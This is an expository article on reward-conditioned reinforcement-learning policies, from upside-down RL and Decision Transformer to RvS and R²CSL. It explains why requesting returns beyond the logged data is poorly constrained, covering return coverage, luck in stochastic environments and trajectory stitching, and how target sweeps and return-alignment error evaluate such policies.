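# Asking a reward-conditioned policy for more than its data contain, and the Bayesian reparameterisation proposed as a remedy

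## Policies that take a target return as an input

Reinforcement learning is machine learning in which an agent learns to act from numerical rewards. At each time step the agent observes a *state* $s$ (for a simulated robot, the positions and speeds of its joints), takes an *action* $a$ (how hard each motor pushes) and receives a reward $r$ along with the next state. A run from start to finish is an *episode*, and the sum of its rewards is the *return*. Some authors discount the sum, so that later rewards count for less. A *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. The usual goal is a policy with the highest average return. Most algorithms pursue it by learning to predict future reward, by adjusting the policy in a direction estimated to raise that return, or both.

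A *reward-conditioned policy* (some authors write "return-conditioned", which means the same) has an extra input. It has the form $\pi(a \mid s, R)$, where $R$ is the amount of reward that is to follow, and the user chooses $R$ when running it. With a low number the agent should do poorly, and with a high one it should do well. Training such a policy only requires predicting which action came next in a record of past behaviour, an ordinary supervised-learning problem of the same kind as labelling photographs. The awkward part is the top of the range, because users mostly want high returns, and often higher ones than the record contains. (The name has a second, unrelated use: Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, condition the agent on the parameters of the reward function, not on an amount of return.)

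Much of the research on these policies is *offline*. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, define the offline problem as one where the algorithm gets a fixed dataset and no access to the environment. The policy that produced the data, often unknown and often a mixture of several, is the *behaviour policy*, written $\beta$. Asking for too high a return is riskier offline, because the agent cannot try for it in the environment and learn from the result before it goes into use.

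### Labelling, fitting and counting down

Suppose the log holds one episode of three steps, with rewards 2, 0 and 3. The *return-to-go* at a step is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end:

| Step | State | Action taken | Reward | Return-to-go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $s_1$ | $a_1$ | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | $s_2$ | $a_2$ | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | $s_3$ | $a_3$ | 3 | 3 |

Each row is a training example. The inputs are the state and the return-to-go, and the correct answer is the action. Nobody has to decide whether $a_1$ was a good move. It preceded a return of 5, so it serves as an example of how to get 5. Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, built their method on this observation: a mediocre episode is useless as a demonstration of excellence but perfectly good supervision for matching its own return. With many episodes, the training step is to choose the policy's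 parameters $\theta$ so that the logged actions become as probable as possible,

$$\max_\theta \sum_{\text{episodes}} \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, R_t), \qquad R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'},$$

where $T$ is the last step. For continuous actions many implementations minimise the squared difference between predicted and logged action instead. The predictor is usually a neural network, though *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning for More Interpretable Optimal Control* (2024) also allows a random forest.

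When states, actions and returns are all discrete, this fit can be computed exactly without a network. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a ratio of counts: of the logged segments that start in state $s$ and collect the requested return in the requested number of steps, the fraction that begin with action $a$. In their toy environment, $a_1$ earns 2 from state $s_0$ and $a_2$ earns 1, and after $a_1$ a further action $a_3$ loses 1. The lookup table for $s_0$ has three entries: $a_1$ for a return of 2 in one step, $a_2$ for a return of 1 in one step, and $a_1$ for a return of 1 in two steps.

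In a realistic problem most queries match no logged segment, so Srivastava and colleagues fit a network and rely on it to generalise. They give the example of an agent that hits a ball a few times and watches how fast it goes. The agent should then be able to work out that a faster ball needs a harder hit. This intuition is the main reason to expect anything sensible from a request beyond the data, and it is reasonable when return grows smoothly with something the agent controls, as speed does with force.

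At run time there is no future to sum over, so the user supplies the number. This is the *target return*. The policy picks an action given the state and the target, the environment pays a reward, and the program subtracts that reward from the target before the next step:

$$R_{t+1} = R_t - r_t.$$

The subtraction keeps the input consistent with training, since the labels in the table shrink in the same way. Suppose the user in the three-step example enters 8 and the agent earns 2, then 1, then 3. The policy sees targets of 8, 6 and 5, and the episode ends 2 short of the requested return. Neither 8 nor 6 appears in the log, and 5 appears there only at the first step, not the third. The basic loop doesn't check whether the agent can still earn the remainder in the time left.

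Subtracting a negative reward from the target return raises the target. Srivastava and colleagues found that on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft-landing task, penalties could raise it to a level unachievable from any state. During evaluation, they therefore clipped the target at an estimate of the highest return the environment allows.

### From upside-down reinforcement learning to RvS

The idea took its present form in December 2019, when *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed taking desired rewards as input and outputting actions, whereas standard methods take actions as input and predict rewards. Each command specifies an amount of reward and a time horizon in which to get it. The method was designed from the start to ask for more than the agent has ever achieved. Schmidhuber's first algorithm suggests setting the desired reward to a known upper bound on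 what is possible, or to twice the largest cumulative reward so far (with a positive constant as a floor). But this agent keeps collecting experience and adds every attempt to its training set, so an impossible command is a way of exploring, and a failed attempt becomes an example correctly labelled with the return it achieved.

Srivastava and colleagues, in the companion paper, turned the proposal into a working algorithm that alternates between training and gathering new episodes, keeping only the best episodes in memory. Their requests were more cautious than those in the original proposal. Exploratory commands ranged from the average return of the best stored episodes to one standard deviation above it. For evaluation they used the average itself, assuming the agent could repeat returns it had already seen. They also tested whether the policy was using its extra input by running a trained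 LunarLander agent at a range of desired returns, and the returns it obtained correlated with the requests at about 0.98.

Srivastava and colleagues got very inconsistent results when they simply joined the command to the state vector, so they switched to architectures in which the command multiplies parts of the network's internal signal. Kumar and colleagues independently arrived at a similar design at about the same time, for the same reason. They tested conditioning on the discounted return-to-go and on the *advantage*, which is how much better an action turned out than the average expected from that state. Conditioning on the advantage worked better, but they reported that a significant gap to the best reinforcement-learning algorithms remained. They hoped for a policy that "generalizes to larger returns", and at evaluation they set the target one standard deviation above the mean of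 their target distribution. They also noted, however, that training covers only target values that have occurred in the data.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied the approach to offline learning and replaced the small feedforward network with a transformer, the architecture behind GPT-style language models. The model takes the last $K$ time steps as a sequence of $3K$ tokens, repeating the order return-to-go, state, action. A separate linear layer turns each kind of quantity into a vector of common size (image states go through a convolutional network), and a learned code for the time step is added to all three. A causal mask lets each position draw only on earlier ones, and the model predicts each action from the position of the state just before it. The training loss covers only actions, since predicting states and returns as well brought no improvement.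 $K$ was 20 for most robot tasks and 30 for most Atari games. With $K=1$, the score on the game Pong fell from 106.1 to 2.5, on a scale where 100 is a professional player's score. Chen and colleagues suggest that the context may help the model identify which policy generated the actions, in which case the target return is not the only influence on the model's actions.

The approach was attractive because it might produce good behaviour from poor data. In one demonstration, Chen and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 random walks over a 20-node graph and obtained paths close to the shortest possible, some of which combined pieces of different walks. The model generated its own return values, with a built-in preference for short paths, so nobody had to guess a target.

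The Decision Transformer paper also reports a case of exceeding the data. When the trained model was run at many target returns, requested and obtained returns were highly correlated on every task. On "some Atari tasks like Seaquest", the model could be prompted with returns above the best episode in the dataset, from which the paper concludes that it is "sometimes capable of extrapolation". That claim is modest, and other numbers in the paper make it hard to tell how far the model exceeded its data. The Seaquest target in the main experiments was 1,450, described as about five times the dataset's maximum, which puts the maximum near 290. But plain imitation, with the same network and data but no target, averaged a raw score of 968.6. It is not believable that imitation averaged more than three times the best episode in its data, so the two figures are probably on different scales. Qbert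 has the same problem (an implied maximum of about 500 and an imitation score of 2,464). The plot behind the claim may well use one consistent scale, in which case the claim stands. Even so, scores far above the data were possible on Seaquest, where Decision Transformer scored about 1,129 and the professional player scored 42,055.

Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) asked in *RvS* (reinforcement learning via supervised learning) how much of this machinery was necessary. Their policy is an ordinary feedforward network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, and its input is the state joined to the target. The target is the average reward per remaining step rather than the sum. They always compute the remaining steps from the maximum episode length, so an episode that ends early counts as earning zero from then on. Srivastava and colleagues could not train this plain design reliably, and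 Emmons and colleagues think the difference in results may be due to capacity and regularisation. A reward-conditioned network has to represent bad behaviour as well as good, so it needs to be larger than the networks commonly used for a single policy.

### The D4RL tasks and the targets people enter

Decision Transformer, RvS and much of the later work use D4RL, a benchmark by Fu and colleagues. It includes three locomotion tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, called HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner), Hopper (which has one leg) and Walker2d (a two-legged walker). All three move in a vertical plane and are rewarded mainly for moving forward. Each task comes with several datasets, and the important difference between them for reward-conditioned policies is the spread of returns.

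- *Medium*: one million steps from a single policy whose training Fu and colleagues stopped early. Chen and colleagues put its score at about a third of an expert's.
- *Medium-replay*: everything the learning agent experienced on its way to the medium level, so a range from hopeless to middling. These sets are small, between about 100,000 and 200,000 steps in the original release.
- *Medium-expert*: equal parts medium and expert data, two million steps in all, with returns in two separate clusters.

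To compare tasks, Fu and colleagues rescale returns to a *normalised score*,

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}.$$

On D4RL's normalised scale, 0 is the average return of an agent acting uniformly at random. For the locomotion tasks, 100 is the return of an agent trained with soft actor-critic, a standard online algorithm. A policy can score above 100, as Decision Transformer does on Hopper medium-expert with 107.6. In *Minari*, which describes a newer dataset library, Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) still call D4RL the default offline benchmark, though the software that generated its data is no longer maintained. Their locomotion experts are stronger than D4RL's, by a factor of 1.34 on HalfCheetah and 1.49 on Walker2d, so a score of 100 on their scale means a higher return and the two sets of scores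 are not comparable.

High scores on this benchmark are not enough to show that a policy can achieve higher returns than its data contain. Emmons and colleagues compared methods by their average score over twelve locomotion datasets (the nine above and three of random behaviour). Given a high target return, Decision Transformer scores 57.0 and RvS 54.7. Imitating only the top tenth of episodes, without a target return, does about as well at 56.2, while imitating all episodes scores 39.6.

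The targets behind such scores vary a lot. Chen and colleagues used one target per robot, set near expert performance for Hopper (a return of 3,600) and Walker2d (5,000), but at half the expert level for HalfCheetah (6,000), where that worked better. The Hopper target is roughly three times what the behaviour policy typically got in the medium data. Emmons and colleagues tuned the target for each dataset, with values ranging from 110 on medium-expert data down to 40 on HalfCheetah medium, apparently on the normalised scale. Plain imitation scores 42.6 on HalfCheetah medium, so the best target there was no higher than the typical return in the data. They tuned by running the policy in the simulator, which a user with only logged data cannot do, and they list choosing the target truly offline as an open problem.

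General descriptions of the method give simpler advice, which is to set a high target. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a tutorial, tells the user to set the reward input to its maximum. In *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues write that the initial target is "generally set to a value higher than the maximum theoretical return", to push the model towards better episodes. They add that excessively high or low targets generally make Decision Transformer perform worse.

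## Why the data do not say what to do for an unseen return

Suppose the log is infinitely long and the network can represent any function. The ideal policy is then a ratio of counts, as in Srivastava and colleagues' lookup table: of the visits to state $s$ that went on to earn a return-to-go of $R$, the fraction on which the behaviour policy $\beta$ took action $a$. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, rewrite this fraction with Bayes' rule:

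$$\pi(a \mid s, R) \;=\; \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(R \mid s, a)}{P_\beta(R \mid s)}.$$

Here $P_\beta(R \mid s,a)$ is the probability of earning exactly $R$ if the agent takes $a$ now and the behaviour policy picks every later action. The denominator $P_\beta(R \mid s)$, called the *return coverage* of the target $R$ at $s$, is the same probability when the behaviour policy also picks the first action.

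So the ideal reward-conditioned policy is the behaviour policy with its probabilities reweighted. Say that $\beta$ takes $a_1$ nine times in ten and $a_2$ once in ten, and that a return of 10 follows $a_1$ in 2% of cases and $a_2$ in 30%. The coverage of the target 10 is $0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.30 = 0.048$, and the conditional policy picks $a_2$ with probability $0.03/0.048 = 0.625$. The action that is fifteen times as likely to deliver the return gets less than two thirds of the probability, because the behaviour policy rarely took it. (Ding, Che and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Reparameterization of Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Energy-based Models*, use the two factors in the numerator as the parts of their model.)

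### Zero divided by zero

Now let $R$ be a return that the behaviour policy never earns from $s$. The denominator is an average of the numerators' second factors,

$$P_\beta(R \mid s) = \sum_a \beta(a \mid s)\, P_\beta(R \mid s, a),$$

and a sum of non-negative terms is zero only if every term is zero. The formula therefore gives $0/0$ for every action. It doesn't favour the best action in the data, or the behaviour policy, or anything else.

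The training loss also gives no weight to a pair of state and return that never occurs in the log, because it averages only over the pairs that do. Two networks can agree on every logged pair, behave in opposite ways at $(s,R)$, and have the same loss. More data from the same behaviour policy would not separate them. The trained network's behaviour at $(s,R)$ depends on its architecture, its initial weights, the regularisation and the path the optimiser took. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls a target far above the data "an extrapolation request" that the training objective does not constrain.

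Extrapolation can still work, and probably would in Srivastava and colleagues' ball example. Ding and colleagues are pessimistic about the general case because in almost all reinforcement-learning tasks "low-reward trajectories look very different from high-reward ones". For example, scaling up the movements of a robot that falls over after two steps would not make it run.

The formula treats returns as discrete. If returns are real numbers, any exact value has probability zero, so densities replace the probabilities, and the network has to fill the small gaps between logged returns. Filling a gap between 99.8 and 100.1 is ordinary interpolation, but targets far from any return logged at $s$ are difficult.

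Most of the theory excludes this case by assumption. Brandfonbrener and colleagues require positive coverage. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, assumes that success is possible from every state before the end, explicitly to avoid dividing by zero. Their results cover targets that the behaviour policy sometimes reaches, so they do not apply when a user asks for more than that.

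### Losing support during an episode

A target return can be well covered by the data at the start of an episode but become impossible a few steps later. Ding and colleagues illustrate this with a robot climbing stairs. One bad move leaves the robot in a state where it cannot reach the goal in the single step remaining, but its target still includes the reward for getting there. Training never paired that state with that target, because every label in the log is a return the agent earned.

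Their other example comes from the Atari game Pong, where by their account the first player to 20 points wins. The agent has lost 19 points and its target is still 20, so it would have to score 20 times in a row. The rules allow this, but the data are unlikely to contain such a comeback because they cover only what the behaviour policy achieved. The usual countdown makes things worse, as it did on LunarLander, because an agent that started with a target of 20 and lost 19 points without scoring would now have a target of 39.

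In a deterministic environment, taking $a$ from $s$ always gives the same reward $r$ and the same next state $s'$, so $P_\beta(R \mid s,a) = P_\beta(R - r \mid s')$. The ideal conditional policy only takes actions for which the left side is positive, so the reduced target $R - r$ also has positive coverage at $s'$. An agent that starts with a supported target and follows this policy exactly therefore never leaves the data. A target can lack support mid-episode because the environment is random, because the network approximates the ideal policy imperfectly, or because the target had no support at the start. Real applications usually have at least one of these problems.

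### Returns that came from luck

Coverage alone isn't enough for good behaviour, even with infinite data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives conditions that are. Let an episode last $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and let $J(\pi)$ be the average return of policy $\pi$. The theorem has three assumptions:

- *Return coverage*: from every initial state, the behaviour policy earns the target return with probability at least $\alpha$.
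- *Near-determinism*: for every state and action, the reward and next state differ from one fixed outcome with probability at most $\epsilon$. The initial state may be random.
- *Consistent countdown*: the target falls by exactly the reward received at each step.

The ideal conditional policy then falls short of the requested return by at most

$$\mathbb{E}[R_1] - J(\pi) \;\le\; \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2,$$

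where $R_1$ is the initial target.

The proof is easiest to follow when $\epsilon = 0$. Write the probability of a whole sequence of actions as a product of the Bayes formula over the steps. Because the environment is deterministic, the numerator at one step equals the denominator at the next, so they cancel down the line and leave

$$\pi(a_1,\dots,a_H \mid s_1) = \frac{\prod_t \beta(a_t \mid s_t)}{P_\beta(R_1 \mid s_1)} \quad\text{if the sequence earns } R_1,\text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

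The policy replays the behaviour policy's successful action sequences in their original proportions and achieves exactly the requested return. If the request is the best possible return and the coverage is positive, the policy is optimal. With a little randomness, the cancellation is imperfect at every step, and each step's error is divided by the coverage, which gives the factor of $1/\alpha$.

As coverage goes to zero with $\epsilon$ fixed, the bound grows without limit. For an episode of 1,000 steps and $\epsilon$ of one in a million, the maximum shortfall is 12 for a target that the behaviour policy reaches in a tenth of episodes. For a target reached once in a thousand episodes, it is 1,002, which is more than the largest possible return, so the bound guarantees nothing. In a fully deterministic environment, the bound is zero for any positive coverage. The theorem doesn't apply when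 coverage is zero.

The dependence on $\epsilon/\alpha$ is real and not a weakness of the proof. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show this with a one-step gamble. The safe action always pays $1-\epsilon$. The risky action pays 1 with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise nothing. The behaviour policy picks each half the time. If the user asks for 1, the safe action has never produced that return, and

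$$\pi(\text{safe} \mid R=1) = 0.5 \cdot \frac{0}{0.5\,\epsilon} = 0.$$

The policy always gambles and loses $1 - 2\epsilon$ on average compared with playing safe. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ the figures are:

| Policy | Probability of the safe action | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Conditional policy, target 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Conditional policy, target 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 |

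Here the data do determine what to do when the target return is 1, but doing it is fifty times worse than following the behaviour policy. Lowering the target to 0.99 fixes the problem, but a user who doesn't already know the environment can't tell from the returns alone that 1 was luck and 0.99 was not.

In another of their examples, no target return produces the best policy. The good action gives a return of 1 with probability $1-\epsilon$, the bad action gives a return of 1 with probability $\epsilon$, and the behaviour policy takes the good action only with probability $\epsilon$. Each action therefore accounts for half of the returns of 1 in the data, so the conditional policy given a target of 1 picks each action half the time. Its average return is 0.5, whereas always taking the good action would average $1-\epsilon$. The only other return in the data is 0, and conditioning on that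 gives a lower average.

With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the behaviour policy in this second example succeeds about 2% of the time, so 50% is a large improvement. Russo explains why the two examples turn out so differently. If the outcome is either success or failure, and success is what the user cares about, Russo proves that exact conditioning never does worse than the behaviour policy. The relative improvement at each state is at least the variance of the actions' success probabilities divided by their squared mean. The improvement is small when the actions have similar success rates. With two equally frequent actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, conditioning raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible gain. But in the gamble, conditioning on a return of 1 treats a return of 0.99 as a failure. The condition no longer matches what the user wants, so Russo's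 guarantee does not apply.

Russo gives an example with 100 actions, all equally common in the data. One reliably yields a reward of around 0.9. The other 99 average 0.5, but their rewards cluster near 0 and 1. Suppose the policy imitates only the choices whose reward exceeded some threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, the reliable action qualifies about 92% of the time and a typical volatile one about 30%. At 0.99, the volatile action qualifies more often, roughly 6% of the time against 1.5% for the reliable one. Raising the threshold therefore improves performance at first. But a policy that imitates the actions on lucky trajectories "cannot re-create the luck", in Russo's words, so raising the threshold further eventually takes performance below that of the behaviour policy.

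When no action would otherwise reach the target return, a very small amount of randomness can determine the ideal policy. If two actions both always return 5, the ideal policy for a target of 8 is undefined. If the second action instead returns 8 once in a million tries, the ideal policy for that target always takes the second action. If the first action had the rare return instead, the policy would always take the first. Two almost identical environments can therefore have opposite ideal policies for the same target. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and Faccio, 2025) studies this kind of dependence formally and derives estimates of how stable such policies are when the transition probabilities change.

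One response is to condition on a learned estimate of the expected return instead of the return that occurred, as Paster, McIlraith and Ba do in *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022). In their stochastic tasks, their agent's average return was often close to the target, whereas the return achieved by ordinary return-conditioning "may not correlate" with the target.

Random outcomes don't always make a reward-conditioned policy perform badly. Rawat simulated a shop that prices perishable stock under random demand, and set the target close to what an optimal policy earns. RvS, a plain feedforward policy, reached 97.0% of the optimum and Decision Transformer reached 96.3%. But imitation without any target reached 96.8%, so the target contributed almost nothing. When Rawat made the behaviour policy nearly random, the two conditioned policies dropped to 86%, while imitation stayed at 95% or above.

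### Returns seen only a few times

The discussion so far has assumed an infinite log. In a finite log, high returns are usually rare, so the fraction in the Bayes formula must be estimated from a few examples. Ding and colleagues give a small example in which only three samples at a state achieved the high return, and none of them contains an action whose true probability given that return is one half. This happens one time in eight, since $(1/2)^3 = 1/8$. A network that fits these samples perfectly learns that the action never leads to the high return. If one visit in a thousand leads to the high return, collecting three such samples takes about 3,000 visits to the state.

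A network might use information from the much more numerous low returns. Brandfonbrener and colleagues think it can, if the class of policies it can represent is small and well structured. Ding and colleagues argue that standard networks tend to treat each return level as a separate problem. Whether a network shares information across returns depends on the network, so the mathematics doesn't settle the question.

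Theorem 2 of Brandfonbrener and colleagues covers the step from the ideal policy $\pi$ to a trained one, $\hat\pi$. It has two assumptions. *Bounded occupancy mismatch* means that no state is more than $C$ times as common under the ideal conditional policy as under the behaviour policy. Return coverage now has to hold at every state, not only at the start: the current target must have probability at least $\alpha$ wherever the agent is. Then

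$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{C}{\alpha}\,H^2\sqrt{2L},$$

where $L$ is the network's average prediction error over the states and returns in the behaviour policy's data, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true action probabilities.

The factor $1/\alpha$ arises because training averages the error over returns in proportion to how often they occur. A target that makes up 1% of the returns at a state contributes 1% of the loss there, so the network can be badly wrong about it and still have a low average error. For any error above zero, the bound goes to infinity as coverage goes to zero. With ten steps, $C = 1$ and coverage of 1%, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most one point requires $L$ to be below $5 \times 10^{-9}$. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also derive a sample-size version of the theorem, in which the error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples.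 Keeping that bound fixed while halving the coverage therefore takes sixteen times as much data, although they don't know whether the fourth root is the best possible rate.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic example to show that the policy can fail, since a bound that grows without limit doesn't prove this. At the first state, the agent chooses between $a_1$, after which it can get a reward of 1 per step, and $a_2$, after which it can get only 0.5 per step. The behaviour policy takes the rewarded action 10% of the time after $a_1$ and 50% of the time after $a_2$, and any wrong choice ends the rewards.

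Reaching a target of $k$ from the better place takes $k$ correct choices in a row, with probability proportional to $0.1^k$. From the worse place it takes $2k$, with probability proportional to $0.5^{2k} = 0.25^k$. The worse route is therefore $2.5^k$ times as likely to have produced the return, or about 98 times for a target of 5. Raising the target increases the probability that the policy gives to the wrong action, up to $H/2$, where the worse route runs out of steps. Only targets above $H/2$ favour $a_1$, and the behaviour policy reaches those with probability at most $10^{-H/2}$. The log therefore needs on the order of $10^{H/2}$ episodes to include such a return, or ten billion for an episode of 20 steps.

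The environment does not cause this difficulty. About one episode in twenty shows the rewarded action in the better place, so an algorithm that looked at single steps would soon learn its value. *Dynamic programming*, the basis of most standard reinforcement-learning methods, does this by estimating an action's value as its immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next state. It needs data on the individual transitions, not on a complete successful episode.

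The same problem appears with neural networks. Brandfonbrener and colleagues collected random walks by a point moving in a plane and gave a reward of 1 inside a goal region and −1 in a ring around it. A walk that reached the goal usually spent longer in the ring, so positive returns were very rare. Neither RvS nor Decision Transformer learned to earn a positive return. When the reward increased smoothly towards the goal, the return-conditioned methods did well, though not as well as implicit Q-learning, an offline method based on dynamic programming.

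Dynamic programming has drawbacks too. In *Free from Bellman Completeness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) construct environments where a two-layer network of constant width can represent the optimal return-conditioned policy, but the Q-learning network must grow in proportion to the number of states. Deep dynamic-programming methods are also often unstable in practice. Return-conditioning may well be the better choice when the log contains near-optimal episodes and there is little randomness.

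### Joining parts of different trajectories

The most attractive reason to request an unseen return is that the log may contain all the pieces of a better episode without containing the episode itself. Combining those pieces is called *stitching*, and the Bayes formula shows why return-conditioning cannot do it in general. The term $P_\beta(R \mid s,a)$ is the probability of return $R$ when the *behaviour policy* continues after taking $a$ in $s$. If the behaviour policy always followed good early actions with poor ones, those early actions get no credit for the higher return that better later actions would have earned.

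Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a two-step example. Some episodes start at $s_0$, where the behaviour policy picks at random between an action that leads to $s_2$ and one that doesn't. If it reaches $s_2$ in these episodes, it always makes the wrong choice there, and all of these episodes earn nothing. Other episodes start at $s_1$, also pass through $s_2$, make the right choice there and earn 1. A person reading the log can easily see that going from $s_0$ to $s_2$ and then making the right choice would earn 1.

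A return-conditioned policy starting at $s_0$ can be given a target of 0 or 1. Every logged episode from $s_0$ earned 0, so conditioning on a target of 1 gives $0/0$. A target of 0 is supported by the data, but the countdown keeps it at 0, and with that target the policy makes the wrong choice at $s_2$. For the agent to earn anything, the user would have to start with a target of 0 and switch it to 1 at $s_2$. Even then, the agent reaches $s_2$ only half the time. Decision Transformer does worse because it also conditions on the history, and no logged history that began at $s_0$ succeeded.

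The $0/0$ doesn't rule out a network extrapolating to the right answer, so Brandfonbrener and colleagues also tested whether this happens. In their easier dataset, some trajectories led up from the start and others ran from the side of the arena to the goal. RvS did almost as well as dynamic programming, while Decision Transformer failed completely. They then added a third group of trajectories that led from the start in a useless direction, and RvS failed too. They think the target had never caused the stitching, and that RvS, given a target it had not seen, followed the most common behaviour, which in the easier dataset happened to lead somewhere useful.

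Zhou and colleagues later proved that for any return-conditioned algorithm that uses only the current state, there is an environment with deterministic transitions, and a dataset containing every action in every state, where the policy falls short of the best return by at least 0.5. They construct two environments with different rewards but the same table of states, actions and returns-to-go, and no algorithm trained on that table alone can do well in both. Their remedy is to learn a model of the environment and use it to generate the missing trajectories. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that Decision Transformer and RvS fail to stitch on datasets built to test for it, even when data are abundant.

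This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' experiment with random walks on a graph, where Decision Transformer did combine pieces of different walks. An important difference is that their model generated its own return values, so it wasn't tied to a single target counted down from the start.

### Resetting the target at every state

In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose R²CSL. At each step, it sets the target to the highest return-to-go that any trajectory in the data achieved from the current state at that step, instead of subtracting the last reward from the previous target. The target is always supported by the data, and it can rise when the agent reaches a state from which another trajectory earned a higher return.

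In the two-step example, R²CSL sets the target to 0 at $s_0$ and to 1 at $s_2$, the unusual schedule that succeeds half the time. The agent makes the right choice once it reaches $s_2$, but the target at $s_0$ does not direct it there. To fix this, Liu and colleagues relabel the data. Working backwards through each trajectory, they replace a step's return-to-go with its reward plus the best return known from the next state, if that is higher. After one pass, the logged moves from $s_0$ to $s_2$ have the label 1, and the policy takes that route every time. Liu and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment $H-1$ passes are enough to reach the best policy that uses only actions the behaviour policy sometimes takes. By then the procedure closely resembles dynamic programming, though they stress that each pass uses only returns established by the previous one.

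The guarantees for R²CSL still depend on coverage. Its error bound has the same form as Brandfonbrener and colleagues', with $\alpha$ replaced by the probability of the best in-data return at each state, and it also goes to infinity as that probability goes to zero. For large problems, Liu and colleagues estimate the best return by quantile regression, which fits the value that a chosen fraction of logged returns stay below. To choose that fraction, the user has to know roughly how rare the good returns are. In a small maze where 10% of the trajectories showed the way to the goal, a fraction of 0.95 produced stitching and 0.85 didn't. When only 1% did, 0.90 failed and the method needed 0.99.

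On the nine D4RL locomotion datasets, R²CSL built on RvS had a total normalised score of 602. RvS with a fixed target scored between 491 and 524, depending on whether the target was 70%, 90% or 110% of the way from random to expert performance. This comparison somewhat favours R²CSL, because RvS totals 645 on the same datasets when Ding and colleagues take its scores from the original paper, which tuned the targets. R²CSL's practical advantage is that it doesn't require tuning a target in the simulator. It also raised Decision Transformer's total from 673 to 688. On the medium-sized mazes of AntMaze, a D4RL task where stitching is essential, the versions without dynamic programming scored between 0.2 and 3.4 out of 100. A version with a learned value function reached about 50 on the one medium maze for which Liu and colleagues report it.

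R²CSL does not solve the problem of luck, because in a random environment the highest return seen from a state is likely to be the luckiest one. Liu and colleagues state without restriction that their policy does at least as well as any policy with a consistent countdown. However, their proof starts from Brandfonbrener and colleagues' result for deterministic environments, and the claim fails in the one-step gamble, which is random. The best return in that gamble's data is 1, so R²CSL always takes the risky action and averages $\epsilon$, while an ordinary conditional policy with a target of $1-\epsilon$ takes the safe one. Liu and colleagues list stochastic environments as an open problem.

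## How high targets are tested and what trained networks do

When a target has no support in the data, the training loss doesn't determine how the policy responds, so researchers have to run the trained network to find out. They have mostly done this on D4RL's simulated robots, where extra episodes are easy to run.

### The target sweep

A *target sweep* runs one trained policy at many target returns, for several episodes each, and plots the average return achieved against the return requested. In *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, Yang and Zhang (2026) raise the target in steps of 100 from the lowest to the highest return on the D4RL scale and run 30 episodes at each target. On Hopper, where a return of 3,600 is near expert level, this takes about 36 targets and more than 1,000 episodes per policy.

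*Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) marks the best return in the dataset and an expert's return as reference lines on such a plot. A target between the two lines is a return that no episode in the data reached but an expert can achieve. A target above the expert line may be impossible for any policy. Targets just below the dataset's best return can also be difficult, because only a handful of episodes may have come close to it.

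The resulting curve usually resembles one of four shapes:

- *Tracking*: the achieved return equals the target, even beyond the best return in the data. Nguyen and colleagues call this the ideal and say that it may be impossible with poor data.
- *Plateau*: the achieved return follows the target up to about the dataset's best and then stays level.
- *Collapse*: the achieved return follows the target up to about the same point and then falls steeply.
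- *Indifference*: the achieved return is about the same for every target, high or low.

For targets above the dataset's best return, a policy whose performance has levelled off looks identical to one that ignores its target. The two can be distinguished only by testing targets within the data's range, so a sweep that starts at the dataset's best return is not enough to show that a policy uses its target at all.

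### Return-alignment error

Yang and Zhang summarise a sweep over $n$ targets in one number, the root mean squared gap between requested and achieved normalised scores:

$$M = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\text{achieved}_j - \text{target}_j\right)^2}.$$

This is the *return-alignment error*, and lower is better. Suppose the targets are 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and a policy always earns 40. The gaps are 40, 20, 0, 20, 40 and 60. Their squares add up to 7,600 and average 1,267, so the error is the square root of 1,267, or 35.6. The table compares this policy with three others and adds the mean absolute gap, which some papers use instead.

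| Behaviour | Achieved scores | Return-alignment error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference at 40 | 40, 40, 40, 40, 40, 40 | 35.6 | 30 |
| Tracking to 60, then plateau | 0, 20, 40, 60, 60, 60 | 18.3 | 10 |
| Tracking to 60, then collapse to 0 | 0, 20, 40, 60, 0, 0 | 52.3 | 30 |
| Tracking to 40, then plateau | 0, 20, 40, 40, 40, 40 | 30.6 | 20 |

The collapsing policy achieves exactly the requested return at four of the six targets, but its return-alignment error is much larger than that of the policy that ignores the target, because squaring gives its two large misses more weight. The mean absolute error is 30 for both policies.

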